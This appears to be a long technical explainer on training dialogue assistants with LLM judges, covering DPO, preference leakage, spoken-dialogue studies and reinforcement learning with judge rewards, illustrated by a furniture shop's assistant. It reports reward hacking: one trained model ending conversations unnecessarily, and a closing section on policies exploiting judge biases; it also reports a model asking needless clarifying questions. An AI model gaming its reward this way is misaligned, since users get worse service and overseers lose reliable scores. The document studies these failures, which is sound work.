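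A judge that agrees well with people overall can still be bad at picking the best of several replies to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four replies with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same high score, the choice is left to chance, and the expected quality of the chosen reply is about 0.74. The same judge's scores could correlate well with human ratings across a whole dataset just because it gives higher scores to replies to easy prompts.

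Selection also needs at least one good reply to choose from. In the earlier invented experiment, the shop's assistant asked again for the order number in 70% of its replies. If four replies fail independently at that rate, all four will ask again about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The shop must also pay for the extra replies and judging at every turn, and telephone customers have to wait for them.

### Fine-tuning on well-judged conversations

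Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In filtered fine-tuning, the developer keeps the conversations that the judge passes and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's turns in them.

The filter lets through any failure the judge misses. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 conversations contain a failure, and the judge has the 60% recall and 93.3% specificity from the earlier example. It passes 8,400 good conversations and 400 faulty ones, which reduces the share of faulty conversations in the training data from 10% to 4.5%. The conversations that pass also tend to be the easy ones. To keep difficult situations in the data, the developer can generate several conversations for each situation and keep the best.

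Another option is to repair bad replies and train on the repairs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the work from which training on AI feedback developed, used this method to try to make an assistant harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers gave a helpful assistant prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, then had it criticise and rewrite its replies according to written principles. For example, it first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote the reply to advise against breaking in. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites.

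In a second stage, this model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, but the researchers told those comparing the finished assistants to choose the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. This change in instructions may explain part of the improvement.

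### Direct Preference Optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from such choices without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. Each training example contains a context x, a better reply y_w and a worse reply y_l. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

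Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a reply, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence.

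The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for a reward r is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r / β), so we can write the reward as

r = β log (π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on x

Rafailov and colleagues use a standard model of preferences in which the probability of preferring y_w is σ(r_w − r_l). The unknown term is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the DPO formula.

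A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical, so σ is 0.5. With β = 0.1, σ reaches 0.9 only when the probability of the better reply, divided by that of the worse one, has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A much smaller change per token can produce this growth, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each reply has 30 tokens, it is enough to multiply every token's probability by 1.44 in the better reply and divide it by 1.44 in the worse one. With β = 0.5, a factor of about 1.08 per token is enough.

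The formula depends only on the difference between the two replies, so the loss can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the worse reply's likelihood falls faster. A developer should read what the trained model writes instead of relying on the loss.

### From a verdict to a training pair

Suppose the judge has flagged the turn where the shop's assistant asks again for the order number just after receiving the photograph of the cracked lampshade. The developer can turn this verdict into a training pair in four steps.

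1. Cut the conversation just before the faulty turn. Everything up to and including the photograph becomes the context x.
2. Write a better reply from the same point. A language model uses the judge's reason to write a repair, which offers a free replacement for the lamp from order 4471 and asks whether to send it to the same address.
3. Have the judge compare the two replies in both orders, without telling it which is the repair. It prefers the repair both times, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.3.
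4. Apply the filter. If the minimum difference is 0.5, this pair stays in the training set because the scores differ by 0.6.

Step 3 matters because a repair can introduce a new fault. If the repaired reply claimed that the replacement was already on its way, it would avoid the repeated question but mislead the customer. The judge might score it 0.4, and the filter would drop the pair.

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, uses the same minimum difference of 0.5 and also removes pairs of nearly identical replies. For spoken dialogue, *WavAlign* (2026) generates eight replies per prompt, averages the judge's marks for meaning and sound, and keeps a pair of replies only if their averages differ enough. Both filters discard useful close cases, as does the filter on MTDEval's training data.

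It is often better to get both replies from the assistant itself, because if another model writes every preferred reply, DPO may teach the assistant that model's style along with the repair. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) avoids this by sampling 16 replies from the model and having a judge run a knockout tournament to find the two best and two worst. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* suggests using the user's next message, because a model can often improve its reply after seeing the user's reaction. For example, the customer's complaint that she already gave the number would show the shop's assistant what to change.

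### Results for spoken dialogue

The survey *WavChat* (November 2024) described preference training for spoken dialogue models as "virtually absent". Two later studies tried it on a large scale.

#### Pairs from real conversations

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let many people talk freely to Moshi, an open full-duplex model. They transcribed the conversations and deleted the users' audio for privacy. A language model, Mistral Large 2, then scored Moshi's replies from 1 to 5 on seven aspects, including accuracy, safety, interrupting the user and failing to answer. They also used ordinary software to check for timing faults, because the judge couldn't always assess them reliably.

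Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply when the original had a content fault. If the model had interrupted the user, in the preferred version it waited until the user had finished. Speech software then recreated the users' turns with their original timing and voiced the new replies. The table shows the trained models' results on three tests of spoken question answering and two of safety.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Questions answered correctly | Safety score | Words before a long pause |
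|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Failures to answer only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

Correcting content alone hardly improved accuracy and worsened the safety score. Training on the pairs where Moshi had failed to answer raised accuracy as much as the final mixture did. There were more of these pairs, and their preferred replies contained full answers from Mistral Large 2, so Moshi may have learned content from them as well as learning to respond. These pairs also made Moshi talk more than four times as long before pausing, so the researchers reduced their share in the final mixture.

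The results also depended on the version of DPO. Ordinary DPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 36.2%. The 39.2% came from a version that divides each reply's log ratio by the reply's length.

Wu and colleagues then had people talk to the old and new models, for a total of four hours per model, and had other people rate the transcripts. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the new model did better on coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer conversations it was still more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. The researchers point out that most of the training pairs dealt with the first faulty reply in a conversation. The raters also couldn't hear the timing, which many of the training pairs were meant to improve.

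*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a stronger test with real users. It randomly assigned users of a live product to the original model or one of two new versions, with at least a million prompts for each. "Love" reactions rose by 9.7% with one version and 28% with the other. The training used a reward model that predicted these reactions, so the result isn't evidence for DPO, but the shop could test a DPO-trained assistant in the same way. The version with the larger gain also showed signs of reward hacking, sometimes ending conversations unnecessarily.

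#### Separate pairs for separate qualities

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated ten possible replies at each turn of recorded telephone conversations. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the text of each reply from 0 to 10. Replies above one threshold became preferred examples and those below another became rejected ones, with a further check for repetition. In pairs about qualities of the voice, both replies had the same words, so the model could learn only from the sound. The full set had 165,700 pairs, of which 51,100 concerned meaning.

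Training on the pairs about meaning raised the average score from 6.18 to 6.33 and cut the share of replies that scored below 5 from 10.2% to 7.1%. The main benefit was fewer bad replies, though some replies became too cautious or generic. Training only on pairs about emotion made the voice match human speech better. Training on all the pairs together improved meaning and sound quality, but made the voice match human speech less well than before training. For a full-duplex model, the average score for meaning rose only from 5.95 to 6.00.

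No people rated these replies. Qwen2.5-7B judged the final test. It is a smaller model from the same series as the judge that labelled the training data, so it may have favoured the trained model.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that overrate a "student" model because it learned from data produced by the judge or a related model. Preference leakage differs from ordinary self-preference because the judge is rating another model's writing.

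The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models compared the resulting students. For each student, the researchers calculated

(win rate with its own teacher as judge − average win rate with both teachers) / average win rate with both teachers

The leakage score is averaged over the two students in a comparison. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, its average win rate is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

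The table gives the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge relates to the model behind the training data | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| Same series | Fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | Fine-tuning | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO | 5.2% |

For two equally good students, 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The effect was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama, and both combinations with a large effect included Gemini.

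DPO had a much lower leakage score, but the method may not be the only reason. The teacher wrote all the training answers in the fine-tuning test but only chose between existing ones in the DPO test, so its style didn't enter the DPO data. Style seems to matter, since in another test, rewriting the replies to remove it reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage is therefore probably higher when the judge writes the repairs than when it only chooses between the assistant's own replies.

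As with self-preference, the simplest remedy is a judge from a different family, with people checking some of the results. If the developer has to use a related judge, contextual calibration can help. This method estimates the judge's bias on held-out examples and adjusts its scores to correct for it. Li and colleagues measured how much more often the judge wrongly preferred the related student than it wrongly preferred the other model. Calibration reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, while prompting alone didn't help.

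Leakage could matter for Arora and colleagues' result, because their trained model won only 55.4% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half. A leakage score of 5.2% is equivalent to a model winning 52.6% of comparisons with an equally good one, so a bias of that size could explain about half of the trained model's lead. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and tests. Wu and colleagues have more secure results because they tested Moshi on questions with known answers and had people rate the conversations.

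### What stored conversations can't teach

Stored conversations show what happened with the old model. Suppose many customers hung up when the shop's assistant asked again for their order number. Once training stops the assistant from repeating the question, more customers will stay long enough to arrange a delivery, but the stored data contain few examples of that stage. A better judge can't solve this problem because it can only assess conversations that took place.

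Training data made for one model can work less well on another, even a similar one. Wu and colleagues used their pairs to train another version of Moshi with a different voice. Its safety score rose by 11 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 1.0, and the average number of words before a long pause rose from 19 to 91. The researchers suspect that training was less effective because the voices in the data didn't match the new model's own.

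Comparing a single pair of replies also reveals little about their later consequences. A judge may prefer a reply that immediately arranges the replacement to one that asks which lampshade is broken, even if the question would have prevented the wrong part from being sent.

Developers can reduce these problems by training in rounds, each time using new conversations from the latest model and new verdicts on them. Online training collects new replies and verdicts continuously during training. If the stored pairs were written by a different model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred replies.

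### Why many teams still train offline

The main advantage of offline training is that people can inspect the data before it changes the model. They can count the pairs in each failure category, check whether the preferred replies are longer, and read a random sample. If 200 random pairs contain no bad ones, the true share of bad pairs is probably below 1.5%. Counts can also reveal risks. Among Wu and colleagues' pairs with only timing faults, 82% taught Moshi to speak when it had been silent, which suggested that it might start talking too much.

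Developers still have to test the model after training, even if they have inspected the labels. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can realistically understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, which is one reason they preferred a short list of written principles.

Offline training is also easier to run, because it doesn't have to wait for a slow judge and staff can review doubtful pairs. For speech, Wu and colleagues note that online training would require people to keep listening to new replies or software to keep transcribing them. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one developer chose offline methods for its language models to balance performance against the speed of trying new versions. The developer started with about a million conversations and kept about 700,000 after filtering out poor pairs, unwanted behaviour and excessive length.

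A fixed dataset also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the shop's new assistant starts promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer, the developer can search the preferred replies for such promises, remove those pairs, and train again from the original model.

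## Using the judge as the reward during reinforcement learning

Online training uses fresh conversations, so the furniture shop could train its assistant on situations that are rare in its stored conversations, such as arranging a delivery.

### One training step

A single step has five parts.

1. The software samples a batch of situations, say 64. In one of them, a customer has given her order number and just sent a photograph of the cracked lampshade.
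2. The policy makes eight attempts at each situation. It can hold a whole conversation with a user simulator, or continue a recorded conversation from a chosen point.
3. The judge scores all 512 results. These scores are the rewards.
4. The software computes each result's advantage within its group of eight.
5. Training updates the policy using these advantages. It ignores the simulator's tokens, because the policy didn't write them.

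The next step starts with the updated policy. Continuing a recorded conversation makes the comparison fairer because all eight attempts answer the same messages. With a simulator, some attempts may get an easier customer.

Suppose the judge gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one of the eight attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the population standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The advantages are

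success: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65

failure: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38

If four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success has a much stronger effect than a common one.

If all eight attempts in a group fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and one that succeeds 1% of the time will do so in about 92%.

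Groups in which every attempt fails are also where the judge's mistakes do the most harm. If the judge wrongly passes one of eight failed attempts, that attempt gets the full +2.65, and the policy learns only from the judge's error in that group. Assuming independent mistakes, a judge that catches 95% of failures will pass at least one attempt in about a third of such groups.

### Separate scores for content and timing

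A spoken reply has to be right in both content and timing, so complete successes are rarer. Suppose the shop's telephone assistant makes eight attempts, and each gets the content, the timing or both wrong. A judge like Dual-Axis, which gives 1 only if both are acceptable, would score them all 0. The table shows what happens if the judge scores content and timing separately and the software adds the scores.

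| Number of attempts | Content | Timing | Single score | Sum | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |

The policy learns nothing from the single score, while the sum favours the five attempts that got something right. Once an attempt gets both right, it scores 2 and has the largest advantage in its group.

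If all eight attempts had bad timing, the policy would still learn about content from the sum, but not about timing. To learn about timing, it needs a timing score with finer steps, so that a reply two seconds late scores higher than one four seconds late.

The sum also fails if every attempt gets exactly one of the two right, because all the sums are then 1 and the policy again learns nothing. The shop could give a bonus for getting both right, but that only helps once some attempt does. This reasoning is only arithmetic, since Chen and colleagues' proposal to train a dialogue model with the Dual-Axis judge remains untested.

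### Rewards from a whole rubric

Rewards are also sparse for text assistants, and a rubric helps in a similar way. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) with an early version, in which an LLM judge checks the policy's output against several criteria and GRPO uses the combined result as the reward. *Grad2Reward*'s own reward is a weighted rubric score of the kind described earlier, with only the positive weights in the denominator.

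The shop's rubric might give 5 points for arranging the right replacement lampshade, 3 for confirming the address and 2 for stating the delivery time, and subtract 4 for asking again for information the model already has. Suppose all eight attempts fail to arrange the replacement. One that confirms the address and states a delivery time scores 5/10, or 0.5. Another that does the same but asks again for the order number scores 0.1. The policy can learn from this difference, but it could also learn to collect the smaller points without ever arranging the replacement.

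#### Turning one verdict into rewards for single tokens

Even with a rubric, every token in an output normally receives the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues instead use the judge's own calculations to divide the reward among the tokens.

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers called an embedding, e_t. After the judge has given its verdict on a criterion, the software calculates how the log-probability of that verdict would change if each embedding changed slightly. The result for token t is the gradient g_t. The software then computes

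b_t = g_t · e_t

α_t = exp(b_t / τ) / Σ exp(b_k / τ)

r_t = α_t · r

Here r is the reward from that one criterion, b_t estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and α_t converts these estimates into shares that add up to 1. τ controls how strongly the reward is concentrated on a few tokens. Computing the gradients takes one backward pass through the judge and no extra training. But the developer needs access to the judge's internal values, which commercial services usually don't provide.

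To calculate the advantages, the software adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the output, then compares this total with the totals for every token in the group. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1, and its opening, middle and closing have shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The totals at the start of each part are then 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The opening rightly gets credit for leading to the useful middle. But the closing's total is close to the 0 that every token gets in an output with no reward, so the closing can have a negative advantage even if nothing is wrong with it.

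The method also divides up rewards only for criteria that the output meets. If no attempt meets any criterion, the model still has nothing to learn from, and an unmet criterion doesn't show which words were at fault. A criterion with a negative weight can show this, because an output meets it by doing the harmful thing. If the shop wants the blame to fall on the repeated question, it should phrase "asks for information the user already gave" as a penalty.

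Zhang and colleagues tested this on small models that wrote single responses to medical and scientific questions. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a medical test with its own rubrics, graded by Qwen3-30B.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 45.5 |
| GRPO with one reward per output | 39.5 | 47.8 |
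| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 51.1 |

On HealthBench and another medical test, the smaller model matched ordinary GRPO in a little over half as many training steps. A second grader, from the Mistral family, gave lower scores but the same ranking. These scores all come from language models, so they don't establish that a patient or doctor would notice the improvement.

The researchers also tried dividing the reward by the size of the gradients alone. They conclude that every version with token-level rewards beats ordinary GRPO, but their GRPO row repeats the untrained model's scores. With the correct scores, both of the simpler versions beat GRPO on two of the four tests and lose on the other two, including HealthBench. Token-level rewards can therefore do worse than a single undivided reward if they are divided poorly.

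### Credit across turns

A reply's effect may only appear several turns later. A judge that scores each reply before seeing the later turns may therefore prefer an assistant that guesses which of two lamps is broken over one that asks the user.

To estimate a reply's later effects, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate what happens next. For each possible reply, the policy and a user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation for up to two further turns. They do this three times, and the reply's reward is the average of

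R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The token count covers what the user reads and writes, λ sets the penalty for length, and an LLM judge scores qualities such as how well the assistant engages with the user. Suppose guessing the lamp leads to the right replacement in one of three continuations, and asking leads to it in all three. Based on task success alone, the reward would be 0.33 for guessing and 1 for asking.

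In one of the researchers' examples, a user wanted a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately wrote code and made several choices the user hadn't requested, while the other asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored 0 on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the question received a much higher reward, because the user's answers led to a correct function.

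Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first offline and then online. DPO can also run online if the pairs come from the current policy's replies. The last three rows show an LLM judge's interactivity scores out of 100.

| Measure | Prompt asking for questions, no training | Offline DPO | Offline, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, word overlap with the target (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
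| Code, share of solutions that pass | 11.0% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Maths, share of answers correct | 12.5% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 62.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 33.7 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, maths | 46.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

The online stage raised interactivity by 5 to 10 points and hardly changed task success, where one percentage point in maths is two problems out of 200. Interactivity was also part of the training reward, so one would expect it to rise most. Online training with PPO had more mixed results. It improved documents and code compared with the fine-tuned model it started from, but maths accuracy fell slightly, as did interactivity on code and maths.

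The trained model also learned to ask questions when it didn't need to. On a separate question-answering test, the version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### What the judging costs

Simulating each reply's future multiplies the number of judgments. If the shop used CollabLLM's settings for 64 situations with eight possible replies each, it would need 64 × 8 × 3 = 1,536 judgments for one turn. If each judgment took ten seconds and 64 could run at once, judging would take four minutes per step, or 33 hours over 500 steps. At 3,000 tokens per judgment, those 500 steps would use 2.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,300 at the earlier round price of $1 per million. Scoring 512 complete conversations once each would take a third of the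 time and cost a third as much, but it would not give a separate estimate for each reply.

The delay also leaves expensive processors idle unless they generate the next batch of conversations while the judge works. Those conversations come from a policy that hasn't yet been updated on the latest scores, and the longer the judge takes, the more out of date they are.

Using a smaller judge also saves time and money. When Zhang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter policy, replacing a judge of the same size with Qwen3-30B raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. The differences on the other three tests were even smaller. This suggests that a small judge may be good enough when the rubric leaves little to interpret, but the shop should first check it against its own human labels, because the policy will also learn from the judge's mistakes.

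### When the simulated user gives the reward

A user simulator determines which situations the policy practises. If it also supplies the reward, the policy depends on one model for both. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for emotional support.

DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply from the policy, it reasons about how the person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to zero. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

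The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 invented situations and tested it on 100 others. With PPO, its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In casual chat, which wasn't part of the training, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. The model's mathematical ability hardly changed.

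GRPO reached 72.0 on the same test. But on 30 test conversations tracked during training, GRPO's best score was 83.8 and PPO's was 79.7, so the results don't clearly favour either method. Both methods did better when the policy reasoned before each reply.

By default, DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the reward in training and the score in the test. Testing on new situations shows that the policy didn't just memorise the old ones, but it may still have learned phrases that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly and people find tiresome. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning but, unlike in mathematics, there is no correct answer to check the score against. They also cite evidence that the emotion score correlates with established measures of empathy. This supports using the score to compare models that weren't trained to raise it, but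 the correlation may not hold for models that were.

The choice of simulator made a large difference. A harder version was more reserved and accepted 33% of the policy's supportive strategies, compared with 52% for the usual one. The table shows average emotion scores for policies that reasoned before replying.

| Simulator used in training | Test with the usual simulator | Test with the harder simulator |
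|---|---|---|
| Usual | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with the harder simulator gave worse results even on the harder test. The policy trained this way without reasoning reached only 19.8 on the usual test, barely above its starting score. Wang and colleagues suggest that a very demanding simulator gives the policy too little useful feedback while it is still exploring, which is the problem of sparse rewards again.

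For the shop, this is a reason to start with fairly cooperative simulated customers and add difficult ones as the assistant improves. But an assistant trained only with cooperative customers would get little practice with one who types only "lamp broken".

### Learning when to speak from recorded conversations

Spoken dialogue models can be trained without the simulator or the judge if the aim is only to improve timing. The model continues a recording of two people talking, and ordinary software compares its timing with that of the person it replaced. ORISE (2025) used online reinforcement learning with rewards computed automatically from speech. According to Li and colleagues, ORISE showed that such training can improve spoken interaction, but it gave a single reward for a whole continuation. If the model answered promptly, gave a well-placed "uh-huh" and then talked over the user, all three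 actions would get the same reward.

Li and colleagues' own method, DuplexPO, rewards short stretches instead. It is meant to teach a full-duplex model when to speak without changing its knowledge. The researchers suspected that training a model to imitate casual human conversations makes it worse at following instructions and reasoning, because people chatting on the phone are not trying to be helpful assistants.

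#### The training windows

The recordings come from Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations, and Seamless, the collection that Chen and colleagues also used. In each recording, one speaker is treated as the user and the other as the assistant. Each time the assistant speaks, the software cuts a window from one second before they start to two seconds after they finish, and shortens the window if it would overlap with the next one.

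Each conversation supplies up to three windows with full turns and one with a backchannel. Everything before the window stays as recorded. Within the window, the model produces four different continuations, deciding every 0.08 seconds whether to speak. GRPO compares them and trains the model only on the decisions made inside the window. A penalty discourages large changes to the model, which should help it keep its other abilities.

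Starting the window much earlier than the person's first word sharply lowered the average reward, but extra time at the end made little difference.

#### The timing reward

The reward is a weighted sum of four parts, and the first three count only in windows that contain the relevant event.

| Part | When it counts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a turn | The person began a turn | exp(−τ² / 2σ²), where τ is how many seconds the model started before or after the person; 0 if it stayed silent |
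| Backchannel | The person gave a backchannel | 1 if the model spoke at the same moment, falling towards 0 with distance |
| Giving way | The user barged in | 0 if the model stopped within the time allowed, falling to −1 if it kept talking |
| Regular behaviour | Always | Penalties, down to −1, for patterns such as a backchannel that turns into a long speech |

The tolerance σ is smaller for early starts than for late ones, so talking over the user lowers the reward more than an equally long delay. Suppose σ is 0.5 seconds for late starts, and the four continuations begin 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 seconds late. Their rewards are 0.92, 0.61, 0.28 and 0.06, which give advantages of about +1.39, +0.43, −0.57 and −1.25. This graded reward lets the model learn even when every attempt is imperfect, whereas a yes-or-no score that required a start within 0.1 seconds would give all four continuations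 a reward of 0.

This reward uses word-level timings in the recordings and no language model. An LLM judge is used only in the evaluation.

#### Results

The table gives results on held-out Seamless conversations. The first two columns are for models trained without reinforcement learning. "Neural reward" is a version of DuplexPO, described in the paper's appendix, that used another model to supply the reward.

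| Measure | Fine-tuned without human conversations | Fine-tuned with them | Neural reward | DuplexPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in starting time | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.32 s | 1.03 s |
| Turns started | 91.8% | 79.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Turns ended in time | 78.5% | 63.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Backchannels given | 92.2% | 83.2% | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| Backchannels ended in time | 79.4% | 63.4% | 74.0% | 93.3% |

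Imitating the human conversations made the model's timing worse, while reinforcement learning on windows from such conversations improved it. The pattern was similar on Fisher, where DuplexPO reduced the average starting error from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds. But these tests measure much the same things as the reward, so some improvement was to be expected.

Full-Duplex-Bench v3, a separate test with users who hesitate and correct themselves, is more informative. DuplexPO cut the average delay before answering from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds, and the share of its starts that interrupted the user's speech from 8% to 5%. Moshi took 0.44 seconds and interrupted 12% of the time. But this interruption rate doesn't count starts during a pause in the user's turn, such as when the shop's customer says "my order number is" and looks for her receipt. On a separate measure, DuplexPO always stopped before the user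 resumed, which is better than talking over the user but could still be distracting.

The model kept its other abilities. Its scores rose slightly on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following, speech understanding and reasoning, for example from 54.9% to 56.2% on MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding.

Li and colleagues also had Gemini 3.0 Pro compare the trained model with the model fine-tuned without human conversations. It preferred DuplexPO in 264 of 383 Seamless conversations and the other model in 117. The judge received timed transcripts, counts of overlaps, and the typical pause after the user spoke, so its preference partly restates the automatic measurements. Li and colleagues describe the improvement as better user experience, but no users rated the conversations.

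#### Why the neural reward did worse

The neural reward came from SoulX-Duplug, a model that predicts the state of the conversation from the user's speech, for example whether the user is still holding the turn. The reward was higher when the policy's decisions suited the predicted states. On Seamless, training with this reward gave better timing than imitation but mostly worse than the model that had never learned from human conversations.

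The neural reward looks weaker on Fisher than the appendix suggests, because the appendix table repeats the Seamless figures for the two models without reinforcement learning. When the Fisher figures from the main results are used, the model trained with the neural reward did worse than the first of these models on all five measures. Its average starting error was 1.22 seconds, compared with 0.98.

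The likely reason is that the predicted states are too coarse to show whether the model should start or stop at a particular moment. The comparison also favours the computed reward, because that reward uses the same kind of human timings as the test, while SoulX-Duplug has no access to when the person in the assistant's role spoke. The result is evidence for using exact timings where they exist, but SoulX-Duplug is not an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how well a judge that listens to the whole exchange would do.

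The researchers also replaced GRPO with a form of DPO that used only the best and worst of the four continuations. On Seamless, the share of turns ended in time dropped from 93.6% to 77.8%, while the starting error was about the same. The two middle continuations apparently contain useful information too.

Whatever the reward, a recorded user can't react to the model and continues after an interruption as if nothing had happened. This matters little in a window of a few seconds, but it prevents the model from learning from the consequences of its replies. *CharDuplex* criticizes ORISE and similar methods for this, and uses a language model to play the user during training.

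### Whether people notice the improvement

Among these studies, CollabLLM has the best evidence from people. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each worker used the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model, without being told which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. Of the workers who used the trained model, 57% rated their document as very good, compared with 39% of those who used the original.

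Some participants said that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given, the same fault the furniture shop wants to remove. A general score for interactivity evidently isn't enough to prevent this, so the shop would need a separate criterion for it.

The study shows that people can prefer a model trained on simulated conversations with a reward that includes an LLM judge's score. It doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the reward also included task success and length, and no group used a model trained without the judge's score. The groups also don't allow a comparison of offline and online training.

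The evidence for the other methods is weaker. RLVER raised scores from a simulated user, and Grad2Reward raised scores from two LLM graders, but the main results for both lack human ratings of the trained models. DuplexPO improved measured timing without using a judge as the reward. It is therefore still unproven that using a judge of both content and timing as the reward can improve a spoken dialogue model. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) proposes using scores from a judge that handles text, sound, images and video as a reward, but also leaves this for future work.

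The shop could test the judge's contribution by training two versions of the assistant online from the same starting point. One version's reward would include the judge's score, and the other's would include only what software can check, such as whether the right replacement was ordered. Customers or paid testers would then try both versions without knowing which was which. If people really prefer the judge-trained version 55% of the time, the shop would need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

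## When the model learns to please the judge

A judge that agrees well with human annotators can still be a poor source of rewards, because training makes high-scoring conversations more common, including those the judge scores highly by mistake.

### Why an accurate judge can fail

Suppose the furniture shop's judge is right 95% of the time, but it passes nine in ten long replies that reassure the customer without settling anything. The assistant writes such a reply once in 10,000 attempts. A test sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one, so the shop probably never notices the flaw.

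Training with 512 attempts per step produces 256,000 attempts in 500 steps. If the assistant's habits stayed the same, about 26 of these would be of the odd kind, and the judge would pass about 23. But each pass makes similar replies more likely.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

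J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the output, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. Random errors favour no particular kind of output, so they mostly slow training down. Biases favour the same features every time. By this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average B rises while the average r stays level or falls.

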